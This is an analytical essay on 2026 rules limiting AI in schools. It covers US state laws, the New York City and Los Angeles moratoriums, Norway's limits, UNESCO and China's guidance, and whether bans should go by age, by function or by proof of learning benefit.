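By 10 June 2026, American states had enacted 11 of the 71 bills on AI in classrooms that FutureEd's *Legislative Tracker* (2026) was following. Most deal with teaching pupils about AI or tell districts to write a policy. One of the strictest, the Oklahoma Legislature's *Oklahoma Responsible Technology in Schools Act* (2026), forbids schools from using AI as the "primary basis" for grades, discipline, placement or promotion. It also entitles parents to a yearly list of the AI tools in use and lets them opt their child out without academic penalty.

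The wording "primary basis" is better than the "sole basis" used in some insurance laws, because a token human signature would not obviously satisfy a "primary basis" rule. But a teacher who reads an AI's suggested mark and agrees with it can still say the judgement was hers. Another provision, which requires an educator to review AI outputs before pupils receive them as instruction or feedback, may go further than the legislators intended. Read literally, it permits the British arrangement, in which a tutor checked every message, and rules out any chatbot that answers a class of 30 at once.

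Florida relies more on parents. Its new rules require schools to get parents' consent before a pupil uses AI, and to offer a non-AI alternative of similar quality if they refuse, according to CBS News' *Florida Board of Education passes AI rules for K-12 schools*. The rules also bar classroom AI from simulating an emotional relationship with pupils or subjecting them to "undisclosed" behaviour monitoring, which suggests that a school may monitor pupils if it tells them. Consent is a weaker protection than it looks, because refusing may leave a child working alone while the class uses the program together, and few parents will want that.

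New York City's one-year moratorium keeps generative AI away from nearly 600,000 pupils, from classes for two-year-olds to eighth grade, according to the New York City Mayor's Office (2026). Pupils with disabilities can still use the technology in their individual plans. New York City Public Schools' *A Note from Chancellor Samuels* also bars staff from using AI for grading, behaviour monitoring, placement, promotion or graduation. High schools may join five pilots, in which most pupils will use a tool for 15 to 45 minutes a week.

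On the same day, Los Angeles officials disclosed a moratorium on AI use by all pupils on school devices. Administrators had imposed it without a vote, and school board members learned of it at a committee meeting, according to the Los Angeles Times' *LAUSD adopts moratorium on student AI use* (2026).

Both cities had blocked ChatGPT in the winter of 2022–23 and eased their bans within months (Mills Rodrigo, 2026, *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums*). This time organised parents and teachers support the restrictions, so a quiet reversal is less likely. Enforcement will still be hard. Companies keep adding AI to software that schools already use, and switching it off across a whole district may be impossible (Klein, 2026, *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything*).

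### Norway, UNESCO and China

Norway introduced national limits on generative AI in schools in August 2026. Pupils in grades 1 to 7, aged 6 to 13, should generally not use it, and those aged 14 to 16 may use it cautiously with a teacher supervising, according to Reuters' *Norway imposes near ban on AI in primary school*. The prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, argued that young children would otherwise skip steps in learning to read, write and do mathematics. Germany's education ministers have called a ban "unrealistic and untenable", according to The Decoder's *Norway bans generative AI tools in elementary schools*.

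UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency, proposed in 2023 that countries set a minimum age of at least 13 for using generative AI in classrooms. That age comes from privacy laws on when children can consent to sharing their data, not from research on learning. UNESCO noted that many people think 13 is too young.

China's guidance for schools limits some uses of AI and encourages others. The Chinese Ministry of Education's *Guide to Using Generative Artificial Intelligence in Primary and Secondary Schools* (2025) says that primary pupils should not use open-ended content generation independently. It bars teachers from letting AI answer pupils' questions in the teacher's place, and says schools should stop treating AI output as the conclusion of an assessment. The same guide recommends AI study partners, lets supervised pupils confide in an AI about their worries, and suggests analysing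 behaviour to warn of psychological crises. An EU school could use camera footage or voice recordings for such analysis only for medical or safety reasons.

The guide is neither a law nor a regulation (China Media Project, 2025), and schools seem to read it loosely. *Chinese schools embrace AI tools, with caveats*, published by the state news agency Xinhua in June 2026, describes approvingly how a sixth-grader, still in primary school, takes hard maths questions to a chatbot. The government wants children to learn AI early, but within limits. In November the ministry told local authorities to assess pupils' AI literacy and monitor misuse, according to Xinhua's *China incorporates students' AI literacy into education quality assessment* (2026).

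| Rule | What it limits | Force |
|---|---|---|
| EU ban on inferring emotions | Reading pupils' emotions from faces, voices and other biometric data | Binding since February 2025 |
| EU high-risk list | Admission, grading, level of education, cheating in tests | Binding, but duties start in December 2027 |
| FERPA and PPRA | Sharing records; surveys on sensitive topics | Binding on schools with federal education money |
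| School consent for under-13s | Companies' use of the data | Federal guidance |
| Oklahoma's act | AI as primary basis for important decisions; unreviewed output | State law since July 2026 |
| Florida's rules | Use without parents' consent; simulated relationships | State rules; district policies due by July 2027 |
| New York City's policy | Generative AI to eighth grade; AI decisions about pupils | Binds the city's schools for one year |
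| Norway's limits | Generative AI in grades 1 to 7 | National standards, with room for exceptions |
| UNESCO's minimum age | Use under 13 | Advice |
| China's guide | Independent open-ended use in primary school | Ministry advice |

### Age, function or proof

A ban by age is the simplest rule to explain, and a teacher can enforce it without knowing how a program works. It also fits the evidence, since hardly anyone has tested generative AI on young children, who lose little by waiting a year. Bills in New York's legislature would make such a ban permanent below ninth grade across the state. Opponents say it would hurt pupils whose schools depend on technology to supplement teaching, according to Hudson Valley Post's *New York Could Ban AI In Most School Classrooms*. The bills define AI very broadly, so this is a fair worry about reading software that adapts to a struggling child. A bigger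 problem is that schools can't control what pupils do at home. A 12-year-old who may not use a tutor that gives hints in class can go home and ask an ordinary chatbot for the answers, which is the kind of use that lowered exam scores in Turkey.

A ban by function targets the harmful use at any age. A school could forbid software that writes the essay and permit software that comments on a draft. Katy, a Texas school district, combines function with age. Pupils up to sixth grade may not chat with generative AI, but their teachers may use approved programs that personalise lessons with AI behind the scenes, as Off the Kuff's *Katy ISD restricts generative AI for its students* describes. One chatbot can both tutor and ghostwrite, depending on what the pupil types, so a rule that separates the two works only if the school buys a version that won't give answers and pupils don't get round it. This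 is much less of a problem for decisions about pupils, because it is fairly clear whether a program is grading an exam or choosing whom to suspend. New York City forbids such uses for pupils of every age.

A duty to prove benefit would require a company to show, before a school buys its product, that pupils learn more with it. The case for this duty is strongest in schools because pupils can't refuse to use the product. Schools can also run trials more easily than most buyers because they already sort children into classes. In addition, American research rules exempt many studies of ordinary teaching methods from full ethical review. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gain of 0.2 standard deviations, slightly less than the English gain in Nigeria, a trial needs about 800 pupils if it assigns them individually. If it assigns whole classes of 25, and 15% of the variation in scores lies between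 classes, it needs about 3,600. That is a lot of pupils for a small company to recruit, but a small share of those in New York City's schools.

Critics can reply that nobody demands such proof of a textbook, and that by the time a trial ends the company will have replaced the model it tested. The second objection is more serious. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) addresses it with quick randomised trials that teachers run themselves, and tests the method by comparing Medly, an AI tutor for British science exams, with ordinary revision. Quick trials can keep up with software updates, but they can't detect effects that take years. A duty to prove benefit would also need to specify the test. If practice scores counted, both Turkish chatbots would have passed, including the one that lowered exam results.

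No American state yet requires proof that an AI tool improves learning before schools buy it. Maryland's 2026 law supports the evaluation and certification of AI tools, and a Utah bill would let schools try products under supervision but expand their use only after an independent evaluation. New York City's review currently covers privacy and security, and the district says it wants to check teaching effectiveness as well. It is preparing what it calls a limited evaluation of its pilots, which up to 50,000 high-school pupils may join. If the district randomly chose which classes started first, it could learn more about those tools than any published trial has. It would still learn nothing about the effects on younger children, who are under a moratorium that expires after a year even if no one has found out whether AI helps them.
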